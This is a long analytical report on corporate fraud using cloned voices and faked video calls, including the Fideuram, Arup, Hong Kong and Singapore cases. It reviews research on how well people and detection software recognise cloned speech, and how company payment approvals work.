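The evidence for AI is strongest in the Singapore case, because the police obtained footage of the Zoom call. The speech did not match the speakers' lips, and all of it came through a single account. These signs show that someone put false audio over recorded video, which ordinary editing software can do. The police inferred the use of AI from distorted backgrounds that partly hid the Zoom logo. They also classified the prime minister's closing remarks as a deepfake. Those remarks acknowledged the victim's attendance, so the fraudsters can't simply have replayed an old speech.

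The claim that the Rubio impostor used AI comes from a State Department cable. Experts could examine the impostor's voicemails, but the department has not published them or explained how it reached its conclusion. The FBI also states as fact that the wider campaign used AI-generated voices, without giving samples or saying how many of the messages contained them.

Reuters and the Italian authorities treated the voice impersonating Crosetto as AI-generated. After the police froze the money, Crosetto wrote of "my falsified voice" in a post quoted by Geo News' *Scammer defrauds Italian businessman of €1m using AI voice*. But he was not on the calls, and the public evidence consists of official statements and the impressions of people who answered the phone. This evidence is about as strong as the evidence that the lawyer's voice was cloned in the Fideuram fraud.

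Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like Wiles's, and the Wall Street Journal reported that AI may have produced it. The German and American warnings about hijacked accounts don't mention AI-generated voices. The hijackers took over thousands of accounts with typed messages from a fake support desk.

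## How voices are cloned and how often the fakes are detected

If software cloned Paolo Nastasi's voice, the copy was good enough to fool Paolo Molesini, who knew the real voice.

### From a recording to new speech

Voice-cloning software typically begins by reducing a recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how a person sounds regardless of what they say. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested six speaker-recognition models whose embeddings contain 192 to 512 numbers. Developers train such a model on many speakers until two recordings of the same person produce similar lists and recordings of different people do not. To compare two voices, the software treats each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and calculates the cosine of the angle between the arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a result near 0 means the voices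 have little in common.

A second model then generates speech that fits the list. It has learned from many speakers how different voices pronounce the same words, so it can produce a sentence that the person in the recording never said. Some newer systems represent sound as a sequence of codes. They predict each code from the ones before it, much as a chatbot predicts words, guided by the text and a sample of the voice.

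Text-to-speech software reads typed text aloud in the cloned voice, while voice conversion software changes a caller's voice into the cloned one. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a voice conversion model that keeps the original speaker's words and the rise and fall of their pitch but replaces the timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different on the same note.

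The two methods allow different kinds of conversation. With text-to-speech, somebody has to write each reply before the software can say it, so an unexpected question causes a pause. This matters little in a voicemail or a short scripted call. A language model can write the replies instead, and *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which such automated callers obtained sensitive information from people.

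Voice conversion lets a fraudster interrupt, hesitate and answer questions almost as quickly as in an ordinary call. But the fraudster's own choice of words carries over, and probably much of their accent and rhythm, so they have to imitate how the impersonated person speaks. The false Nastasi offered to act as intermediary in a deal, which sounds like a real conversation and would have suited voice conversion better, but the press reports do not specify the method.

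A few seconds of audio are enough for a usable clone. Tang and Groh made each clone from a single recording, and the recordings in their study averaged 11.6 seconds. Other researchers used about four minutes per speaker. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, collected at least an hour of speech from each of four newsreaders and mention that one commercial provider suggests at least 30 minutes. More audio probably gives a better clone, but these researchers used different systems, so their results don't show how much better.

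### Taking a clone for the real person

A listener may recognize a cloned voice as a particular person's and still notice that it is artificial. A clone of Nastasi can sound like him despite being slightly robotic, or sound fully human without resembling him. Molesini recognized whose voice it seemed to be, but most research on audio deepfakes concerns whether a voice can be identified as artificial.

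Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran two tests for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings each. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were artificial. Tang and Groh later asked 1,290 listeners a similar question about the voices of 100 public figures and collected 124,876 answers.

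| Pair of recordings | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Listeners took the newer clones for a different person in 41% of answers, but they also rejected 31% of the pairs in which both recordings were real, so the 41% may not mean that these clones were less convincing than the older ones. Tang and Groh took their recordings from separate interviews and podcasts, where the microphone and the speaker's manner may have differed. Barrington's speakers all recorded themselves through the same web application, which probably made the matches easier to hear.

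A fairer comparison places each study's clones on a scale from 0%, the result for a different person, to 100%, the result for the real one. On that scale, Barrington's clones scored about 81% and Tang and Groh's about 77%. The comparison is rough because one study reports medians and the other averages, but the two results are closer on this scale than in the headline figures.

Some clones in Tang and Groh's study convinced nearly every listener, but for 26% of the 400 clone pairs, most listeners answered "different people". A fraudster who listens to several clones and uses the best one would probably do better than the study's average. The ten most active listeners supplied 30% of the answers, so that average reflects a narrower group than the number of listeners suggests.

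Voice conversion has had less testing. Zhou and colleagues asked 17 Mandarin speakers whether two sentences came from the same person. The listeners were right 91.7% of the time when both sentences were natural and 85.1% when one was a converted voice. The sample is small, and the researchers had phonetics experts choose the converted sentences with the best intonation, which a fraudster can't do on a live call.

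Automatic voice comparisons also differ from human judgments. Tang and Groh tested eleven models, and none closely matched the listeners' judgments. The best explained 61% of the variation that a perfect model could have explained. Tang and Groh warn that a bank's automatic voice check might accept a clone that a human would take for somebody else.

### Noticing that a voice is artificial

In Barrington's second test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones.

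Listeners were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. But they made their clones from written transcripts. In voice conversion, a real person supplies the hesitations and rhythm, so keeping the caller talking might help less.

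Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. They made 40 clones, each from about four minutes of speech, and tested them in two experiments with 50 British listeners each. Listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human in the first experiment, and 70% and 72% in the second.

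The study also reports d-prime, which measures how well listeners tell real voices from clones, regardless of their general tendency to answer "human". It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real voices called human, F is the share of clones called human, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. When H is 62% and F is 58%, d-prime is about 0.10. A listener who can't tell the two apart scores 0, and one who calls 84% of real voices and 16% of clones human scores about 2.

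The same listeners were less often fooled by artificial voices that did not copy a particular person, calling only 39% of them human in the second experiment. Copying a real speaker seems to carry over some of the irregularity that makes a voice believable. The conditions favoured the clones, though. Every clip was a read sentence, and the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have left listeners with fewer clues.

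A larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), found that people have become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game, covering 138 speech systems. The players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but correctly identified only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%.

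Growing distrust is a reasonable explanation, and news about deepfakes might well cause it. But the two versions of the game used different real recordings, so harder clips may explain some of the drop. The average for fakes also includes fakes from many old systems. Players recognised only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, almost exactly Barrington's figure for clones.

Bhatti and colleagues asked 22 participants to tell human voices from artificial ones in the openings of scam calls about subjects such as bank fraud and unpaid tax. The participants were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that they relied on misleading clues, and many mentioned pauses, filler words and emotion. But all 16 clips came from two human speakers and two artificial voices, so one unusual speaker could have affected the result considerably. The artificial voices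 were also generic rather than cloned.

Practice helps a little. Accuracy in Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the correct answer after every round, was 67% over a player's first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. But *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* describes brief training that changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices without making them better at identifying those voices. A training course is therefore unlikely to teach executives to detect cloned voices reliably, though it might teach them not to trust a voice just because it sounds real.

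### Voices the listener knows

Most of these listeners did not know the person whose voice they heard. Molesini knew Nastasi, but it is unclear whether this helped or harmed him.

Knowing a person's voice could help a listener detect a clone, because the listener can compare it with their memory of the voice. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy and competent than the recordings. Those who knew the voices rated the clones the same or lower, depending partly on how closely the clone resembled the person. Zhou and colleagues found that listeners judged familiar voices faster and gave lower similarity scores, which suggests they applied a stricter standard. But they were not significantly more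 accurate overall than with unfamiliar voices.

However, Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice and played it to people who knew the professor. These listeners recognised the clone as artificial in only 37% of cases. CREST's *synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* suggests, as a possible reason, that personal experience of a speaker may overshadow an objective judgment of the voice.

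*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports the experiment closest to a real fraud. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person received a scam call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from the other's number. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive. With only 14 participants, who described their experiences in their own words, the experiment can't show how often such a call would work. It also can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the trusted number. At Fideuram, it would be similarly hard to separate the effect of the voice from that of the earlier WhatsApp message and the law firm's paperwork.

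### What detection software achieves

Detection software gives each recording a score, and its user decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine recordings that set off the alarm, and the false-negative rate is the share of fakes that do not. Raising the required score reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error at the setting where the two rates are the same. An equal error rate of 5% means the detector wrongly flags five in every hundred genuine recordings and misses five in every hundred fakes at that setting.

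ASVspoof, a series of research competitions, has long provided the standard laboratory tests for detectors. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) reports a best equal error rate of 1.32% on one of that year's three tasks. The harder 2024 edition used speech that volunteers had recorded under varied conditions and included some fakes designed to defeat detectors. Entrants trained their software on eight kinds of fake and faced sixteen in the final evaluation, according to *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024).

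*ASVspoof 5* (2024) reports that detectors that had led the field in earlier years did poorly on its test, but most new entries beat them, some by a wide margin. It also identifies a problem with calibration, which is how well a detector's score matches the actual probability of a fake. Poor calibration would make it hard for a bank to decide what score should trigger an alarm.

Recordings from real use were much harder still to classify. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, mostly on social media or through a free checking service. It measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The audio detectors with freely available code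 had scored close to 1 on older tests, but their AUC fell by 48% on the new recordings, to roughly the level of guessing.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that commercial detectors did better, but that none reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues thought that trained human analysts would reach at least 90%, because analysts checking each other's labels disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items. These analysts could also look for the original source of a recording, which someone on a phone call can't do.

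The test has two opposing biases. People tended to submit recordings they could not judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than ordinary audio. But when the analysts could not determine a recording's origin from its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, which probably made those detectors look better than they were.

Detectors have improved since then. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper that promotes the leading product, reports that by October 2026 thirteen systems had scored above 95% on the Podonos leaderboard, a public ranking of audio deepfake detectors. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was 94.5% accurate, far better than the players. Its accuracy was lowest, at 83.7%, on fakes from the newer systems that predict sound codes.

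A detector that scores well on known material may do worse on a new cloning system. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that the usual test collections contain no speech from several models released in 2024 and 2025. It also notes that most detectors are designed for complete recordings, and that there has been little research on detecting fakes while someone is still speaking. Detection after the call could still stop a payment if the bank waits for the result.

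### False alarms when fraud is rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because almost all callers are genuine. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 calls a year, ten of which use a cloned voice, and its detector correctly classifies 94.5% of both genuine and cloned voices. On average, it will catch about nine of the ten clones and wrongly flag 5.5% of the 99,990 genuine calls, or about 5,500.

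The share of alarms that point to a real fraud is:

(fraudulent calls × detection rate) ÷ (fraudulent calls × detection rate + genuine calls × false-positive rate)

This gives 9.45 ÷ (9.45 + 5,499.45), or about 0.17%. Staff would investigate about 580 alarms for each fraud they found, and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before they found one. If both error rates fell to 0.5%, there would still be about 50 false alarms for every real one.

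The bank could make a larger share of its alarms real by screening fewer calls. If it checked only the 1,000 calls in which someone asked for an urgent payment, and all ten frauds were among them, the original detector would raise about 54 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in seven would be real. Staff could follow up every alarm. The detector would still miss about one clone in eighteen, so a call that raised no alarm could be a fraud.

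Suspicious people also raise false alarms. The players in Müller and Choong's game called 36% of the real recordings fake. They knew that about half the clips were artificial, and employees would presumably be less suspicious of ordinary calls. But an equally suspicious employee would doubt more than a third of genuine calls from executives.

### What a phone line removes

An ordinary telephone line carries only sound between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Many detectors depend on traces of artificial speech at higher frequencies. *SONAR* (2025) describes a detector whose equal error rate rose from about 6% to nearly 50% as its developers reduced the sampling rate from 16,000 to 4,000 measurements a second. The lowest rate preserves nothing above 2,000 hertz, so a telephone line should reduce accuracy less.

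Compression removes further detail. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), one detector's error rate on recordings from real use rose from 8.28% to 25.13% under heavy compression, but lighter compression made almost no difference. A detector trained on compressed speech may learn to treat the marks of compression as signs of a fake and flag genuine callers.

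*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) measures how phone transmission and unfamiliar kinds of fake each affect detection. A standard research detector trained on clean recordings had an equal error rate of 1.73% on familiar kinds of fake and 23.7% on unfamiliar ones. The rate rose to 46.7%, close to guessing, when the unfamiliar fakes passed through an ordinary telephone network.

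Better training can avoid much of this. In 2021, the best competition entry achieved an equal error rate of 1.32% on the same test used for the detector that failed over the telephone. *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a detector built for compressed and interrupted calls, with equal error rates of 0.5% or less for several common forms of call compression. Those are laboratory results, and it is not yet known how well the detector handles fakes from cloning systems that its developers did not have. Podonos has added tests that imitate telephone sound to its leaderboard but has not published results for them.

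The effect of a phone line on human listeners is less clear. It may hide faults in a clone, but it also removes some of the detail people use to recognise each other. Listeners can also blame a bad line when a voice sounds slightly wrong.

Detection software also needs access to the call. Barrington and colleagues note that monitoring live calls raises serious privacy concerns. If a call is end-to-end encrypted, the detector would have to run on one of the two phones. A bank could screen calls that pass through its own switchboard, but the fake Nastasi spoke directly to the chairman.

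### A victim who is not listening for a fake

In most of the experiments, participants knew that some voices were artificial and only had to listen for them. A fraud victim usually gets no such warning and is also busy discussing a deal. The listeners in Barrington's identity test did not know about the clones and mostly accepted them. Their position was closer to a victim's, although they were still comparing voices with full attention.

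Distraction alone may impair detection less than expected. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 participants a simple memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and found that the task did not generally make them worse at detecting the clones. Participants did better when they watched related news footage at the same time. However, both tasks were easy, and the participants knew they were looking for fakes.

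Researchers can run experiments on telephone fraud without warning the participants. For the 2019 paper *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues tried ten versions of a simulated scam call on 3,000 people at a university who did not know about the study. The calls did not use AI clones. A similar experiment with cloned voices of colleagues would show much more about executive-impersonation fraud than another listening test, but it would be hard to run ethically because it would mean deceiving people by impersonating those they trust.

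The effect of context on people's ability to detect fake voices is also uncertain. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, varied the instructions, the emotional setting and the labels on recordings that 47 participants checked for artificial speech. None of these changes had a clear overall effect on accuracy. Participants detected fully artificial speech less often than chance would predict, but they rated its quality differently from that of real speech, so they may have heard a difference without recognising it as a sign of artificial speech.

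But labels and instructions influence people much less than a message from their own chief executive, and Molesini had apparently already accepted such a message when the lawyer called.

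## Earlier company frauds using cloned voices and fake video calls

Fraudsters were using what seemed to be cloned voices to take money from companies nearly seven years before Molesini answered the call from the fake Nastasi. Victims have included a British energy firm, the Hong Kong branch of a Japanese company, the engineering group Arup and a multinational's finance director in Singapore.

### The British energy firm, 2019

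In March 2019 the chief executive of an energy company in Britain took a phone call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000, then about $243,000, to a supplier in Hungary within an hour, and the executive sent the money, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019).

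The caller's voice had a hint of a German accent and the "melody" the victim knew from his boss, according to Sophos' *Scammers deepfake CEO's voice to talk underling into $243,000 transfer*. These details are weaker evidence of software than they seem, because a good mimic could have reproduced them without it. With voice-conversion software, the caller would probably still have had to imitate the accent and melody himself, and text-to-speech software would have slowed the conversation.

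The caller also promised that the parent company would reimburse the payment, according to Trend Micro's *Unusual CEO Fraud via Deepfake Audio Steals US$243,000 From UK Company*. This made the payment look like a short loan within one group. Hudson (2019) counts three calls in *Scammers Use AI-Generated Voice Deepfake to Steal Almost $250,000 from CEO*. In the second, the supposed boss claimed that the reimbursement had gone through, and in the third he asked for another payment. The executive refused because he could see that no money had arrived and the call came from an Austrian number.

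The only source for this account is the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which described the case to the newspaper but declined to name either company. According to Packet Storm's *Forget email*, the insurer believed that the fraudsters had used commercially available voice software. Insurers have good reason to investigate claims before paying them, but those that sell cover against fraud also benefit from publicity about new kinds of fraud. This may have been the first known fraud to use a cloned chief executive's voice, as many accounts say, but the evidence is weak without a recording or a second source.

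### The Hong Kong branch manager, 2020

On 15 January 2020 a company's branch manager took a call that seemed to come from headquarters. The caller sounded like the company's director and said that the company was about to acquire another business and that a lawyer named Martin Zelner was coordinating the purchase. The manager then received emails from Zelner and the supposed director, including a letter in which the director appeared to authorise Zelner to act. The manager transferred $35 million to several accounts at Zelner's request.

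The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner’s Appointment* (2021) gives this account in a single paragraph. Prosecutors in Dubai were investigating the laundering of the money and had asked the United States for the records of two accounts at Centennial Bank. Together, the accounts had received just under $416,000 on 22 January 2020, a little over 1% of the total. The Emirati authorities had traced the money through many other accounts and suspected at least 17 people.

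Forbes found the filing and called the crime a bank heist, and many later reports described the victim as a bank manager. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft*, for example, calls him the company's banker, although the filing it quotes describes him as the company's own branch manager. Forbes updated its article in May 2023 after the Emirati foreign ministry pointed out that the affected company was Japanese. The updated version places the manager in Hong Kong and calls the impersonated man the director of the manager's parent business. The company's name is still not public.

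The mistake matters because if the victim had managed a bank branch, the failure would have been a bank letting a stranger move a customer's money. But he worked for the company that lost the money, so its bank probably received a genuine instruction from someone entitled to give it. Fideuram is a bank, but it lost its money in the same way, on the orders of its own chairman.

Nearly every element of the Fideuram fraud was already present in 2020. The Hong Kong manager heard about a confidential-sounding acquisition, dealt with an outside lawyer, saw a document giving that lawyer authority and sent the money to several accounts in other countries. The main difference is that he heard the supposed director's voice and, as far as the filing shows, only read emails from the lawyer, whereas Molesini read messages from the supposed chief executive and heard the lawyer's voice. The fraudsters may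 have used a real lawyer's name in 2020 as well, since there is a lawyer in the United States named Martin Zelner, who did not reply when Forbes asked him for comment.

Fideuram lost roughly three times as much, but the fraudsters didn't necessarily have a better method. The loss depends heavily on how much the deceived person can send before somebody intervenes, and the chairman of a large private bank can presumably send far more than a branch manager. The acquisition story didn't depend on AI. The callers in the Maire Tecnimont case had used it in India in 2018, with an invented lawyer.

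According to the filing, the Emirati investigation found that the suspects had used "deep voice" technology to simulate the director's voice. This is stronger evidence than an insurer's belief because it comes from a criminal investigation. But the American lawyers were only relaying the finding in a request for bank records, which would have been just as valid if the caller had been a human mimic. The filing does not explain the term "deep voice", mention a recording, or describe how the company discovered the fraud.

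### Arup, 2024

Arup is a London-based engineering and design firm whose projects include the Sydney Opera House. Hong Kong police announced in February 2024 that an unnamed multinational had lost HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

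Il Post's article on Fideuram wrongly calls the victim of the $25 million video-call fraud a major financial institution. The error may come from early reports such as Chen and Magramo's *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*, which described a finance worker at a multinational firm. Readers could easily assume that the firm was a financial one.

The fraud began in mid-January with a message to an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office. It appeared to come from the group's chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a secret transaction. According to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*, the message looked like phishing, an attempt to trick someone with a false message, and the employee was suspicious. The attempt might well have failed if the fraudsters had used only text.

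The fraudsters invited the employee to a video call. The Standard's *$200m lost following CFO's order in meeting* describes an "encrypted trading meeting" with four to six other participants, some of whom he recognised as finance staff from headquarters. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2024), reported that he was the only real person on the call.

A single fake executive would probably have reassured him less. A secret payment is suspicious largely because nobody else seems to know about it, but other finance staff on the call appeared to know. Because he would have expected them to object if something was wrong, their attendance alone made the payment look approved.

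The meeting also made fraud much harder to suspect, because an impostor would have had to fake several of the employee's colleagues at once instead of just typing a message. Baron Chan, the police superintendent who presented the case, said people had previously assumed that such scams involved only two people. A cautious employee in January 2024 could reasonably have treated a group call as a way to check that a message was genuine.

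The fraudsters also contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. This may have prevented another check, because if the employee had asked one of those colleagues whether the chief financial officer was really working on something secret, the colleague might have said yes. Fideuram's finance director, who reportedly received a message of his own before Molesini's order, would have been in a similar position.

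After the video call, the fraudsters went back to text and sent the remaining payment instructions through a messaging app, according to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024. The fake meeting had made the employee trust the sender, so he followed the typed instructions. In all, he made 15 transfers, averaging about HK$13 million each, to five local bank accounts.

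He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters in Britain. Fortune (2024) reports that only a week passed between the first contact and the company's inquiry, but The Standard reports a week of transfers and then another week before he contacted headquarters. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) gives 29 January as the date the fraud was reported to police, which fits the longer timeline better if the first message came in mid-January.

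Arup (2024) puts the damage at £25.4 million, which covers the fraud "along with its associated costs". The HK$200 million lost in the fraud was worth only about £20 million at the time (US$25.6 million in press reports), so the remaining £5 million or so is presumably the associated costs, which Arup does not itemise. Arup's accounts for the following year described the incident as resolved and recorded no further exceptional cost, according to Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting*.

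### Why a recording was enough

According to police, the Arup employee did not talk with his false colleagues during the video call, although some descriptions of the case give the impression that he did. Chan said in February that he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. Hong Kong Free Press also reported that the video was prerecorded and contained no dialogue with the victim. In a reply in June, after four more months of investigation, the government repeated that there had been no interaction during the meeting.

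The Standard reports that the employee briefly introduced himself, which seems to contradict this. But a recording can include a request for the newcomer to introduce himself, followed by a pause. He would then have spoken in the meeting and felt that the others were listening.

A recording's main weakness is that it can't answer questions, so the fraudsters impersonated someone the employee would hesitate to interrupt. The false chief financial officer spent most of the meeting giving orders and ended it abruptly. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, said that subordinates generally may not interrupt their supervisors, and that fraudsters pretend to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their instructions.

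The fraudsters could therefore prepare the video over days, discard failed attempts and use the best version, so they did not need software that could change a face or voice during a live call. Preparing a video this way was far easier than imitating several people in live conversation, so the Arup fraud was less technically impressive than it first appeared.

Accounts differ on where the footage came from. RTHK reported that the fraudsters had based the characters on genuine online conferences, which could mean internal meetings. The government's reply refers to publicly available video and audio, and Hong Kong Free Press mentions YouTube. Using recordings of internal meetings would have required access to Arup's files or help from an insider. Arup says nobody compromised its internal systems, so public footage is more likely.

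That explains the chief financial officer better than the other participants. Senior executives often appear in public videos, but finance staff seldom do. The government's reply mentions only clips of "the impersonated officer". Perhaps the colleagues were mostly silent, and a short clip or even an altered photograph of each might have been enough.

The evidence for AI is stronger here than in the two earlier cases. The police and the victim both say the fraudsters used AI or faked voices and images, and a mimic could not easily have reproduced several familiar faces. It is less clear how much of the video AI generated. Chan's first description would fit real footage with a cloned voice added, and silent participants could have been unaltered clips. None of the accounts mentions a surviving copy of the call, so the police may have had to rely on the employee's description.

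The fraudsters apparently forged documents too, since Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) refers to "fake voice, signatures and images". News reports focused on the video call and left out the signatures, but signed papers have long been part of this kind of fraud and may have helped to get 15 payments through. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, prefers the term "technology-enhanced social engineering" to cyberattack. His term fits, because the fraud consisted mostly of persuading one employee.

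### Two smaller frauds, 2024 and 2025

On 20 May 2024, three days after Arup confirmed that it was the victim of the earlier fraud, an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer of the company's head office in Britain. The two joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes, and the impostor ordered a transfer of nearly HK$4 million (about US$500,000) to a local account.

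The police believe the fraudster altered public videos and played them during the call, according to the Hong Kong government's reply. If so, the videos remained convincing through a call of nearly half an hour, far longer than it takes to give an order. The government did not explain in its reply what happened during that time or how the company discovered the fraud. The wording does not rule out some live conversation in addition to the prepared clips.

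In March 2025 fraudsters in Singapore used both a false lawyer, as in the 2020 case, and a video call like the one in the Arup case. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) reports that on 24 March the finance director of a multinational received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer. The message concerned a restructuring of the regional business and asked him to attend a video conference on 26 March and contact a partner at a law firm.

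A supposed lawyer then phoned him, stressed that the project was important and confidential, and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he learned that the fraudsters had moved the meeting forward to that day, and he joined a Zoom call with what appeared to be the chief executive and others. The fraudsters may have changed the date deliberately, to give him one less day to mention the meeting to someone.

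On 26 March, following instructions from the call and the lawyer, he sent just over US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore. On 27 March the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million. He realised what had happened and alerted the bank. By the end of the next day, police had frozen or seized all the money.

The non-disclosure agreement came before the video call, so the finance director had already promised to keep quiet when he saw the false chief executive. By then he had heard from three apparent sources, the chief financial officer, the lawyer and the chief executive, all reached through the original WhatsApp message. The restructuring story also suited his job, since a finance director would expect to hear about a regional reorganisation before his colleagues did and to keep it secret.

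In the 2025 case, the police state as fact that the fraudsters used deepfakes of the executives but do not say how they concluded this. A year later, after the fake call with Singapore's prime minister, the Singapore Police Force published footage and pointed out the faults in it. There is no comparable public evidence for the earlier case.

### What changed and what did not

| Case | Who seemed to confirm the request | Gross loss | How the victim found out | Who attributed it to AI |
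|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | No one but the caller | €220,000 | A promised reimbursement did not arrive | The insurer |
| Hong Kong branch manager, 2020 | A lawyer, by email | US$35 million | Unknown | Emirati investigators |
| Arup, January 2024 | Several colleagues, on video | HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) | The employee contacted headquarters | Police and Arup |
| Hong Kong trading company, May 2024 | The executive himself, on video | Nearly HK$4 million (about US$500,000) | Unknown | Police |
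| Singapore finance director, 2025 | A lawyer by phone and executives on video | US$499,000 | The fraudsters asked for more | Police |

The clearest change is that fraudsters began adding more people to overcome a victim's doubts. The British executive heard one voice, while later victims encountered a second apparent person, such as a lawyer, or a group of apparent colleagues. AI made it easier to fake the faces of people the victim knew.

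The frauds did not become steadily more technical. The fraudsters who deceived Molesini in 2026 reportedly used typed messages, one cloned voice and forged papers, which is closer to the 2020 case than to the Arup case. They had no obvious need for video, and Molesini, who knew Messina, might have noticed something wrong in a fake video of him.

More sophisticated fakes did not always bring larger losses either. In 2020, fraudsters stole US$35 million using a telephone call and some emails, more than the Arup fraudsters took with a fake meeting. The Singapore finance director lost about US$499,000 after seeing a cloned chief executive on video. The size of the loss probably depended more on when each victim became suspicious than on the quality of the fakes. If the finance director had also sent the US$1.4 million, his company's loss would have almost quadrupled.

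In the three cases where it is known how the victim discovered the fraud, one noticed that an expected payment had not arrived, one spoke to headquarters, and one received a larger demand. None reported detecting the fraud from a flaw in the voice or picture. Each had to compare the story with something outside the call. Two had another chance to do so because the fraudsters tried to get more money, which suggests that a gang that stopped after one payment might have gone unnoticed for longer.

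Distance between offices probably helped the fraudsters in several cases. The British firm had a parent company in Germany, and both Hong Kong companies in the 2024 cases had headquarters in Britain. Staff in a distant office may know an executive's face and voice from presentations without knowing how that person normally asks for money. The Fideuram case shows that distance isn't essential, since Molesini and Messina worked in the same Italian group.

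It is hard to tell how common these frauds are. The Hong Kong government counted three fraud cases involving AI deepfakes from January to November 2024, presumably including Arup and the trading company. For comparison, The Standard reports 31,843 technology crimes of all kinds in the city in the first eleven months of 2023. Arup's experience gave Greig a different impression, which the World Economic Forum quotes in its headline, *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). Both could be right, because the official count includes only frauds that a company reported and somebody recognised as deepfakes, and a company that absorbs a loss has little reason to tell anyone. The public learned that Arup was a victim only because the company confirmed it.

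## How payments are approved and how stolen money is recovered

A fraudster using a cloned voice or a fake meeting still needs someone with access to the accounts to make the payment. Large companies have procedures meant to stop improper payments.

### From a request to a transfer

A large corporate payment usually begins with a request to the finance or treasury department. The requester attaches documents that justify the payment, such as an invoice or a contract. For an acquisition, these would normally include the board's decision to buy. An employee checks the request against the documents and enters the payee's name, account number and amount into the payment system. If the company has never paid that account before, a careful employee also confirms the details with the payee.

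A second employee then opens the payment and approves or rejects it. Under this rule, called dual approval, the software won't release the money until two different people have separately authorised the payment. Banks often call them the maker and the checker. Above a certain amount, the company may also require a more senior approver. These rules work well against typing errors and against dishonest employees, since a clerk who tries to pay himself needs a colleague to agree.

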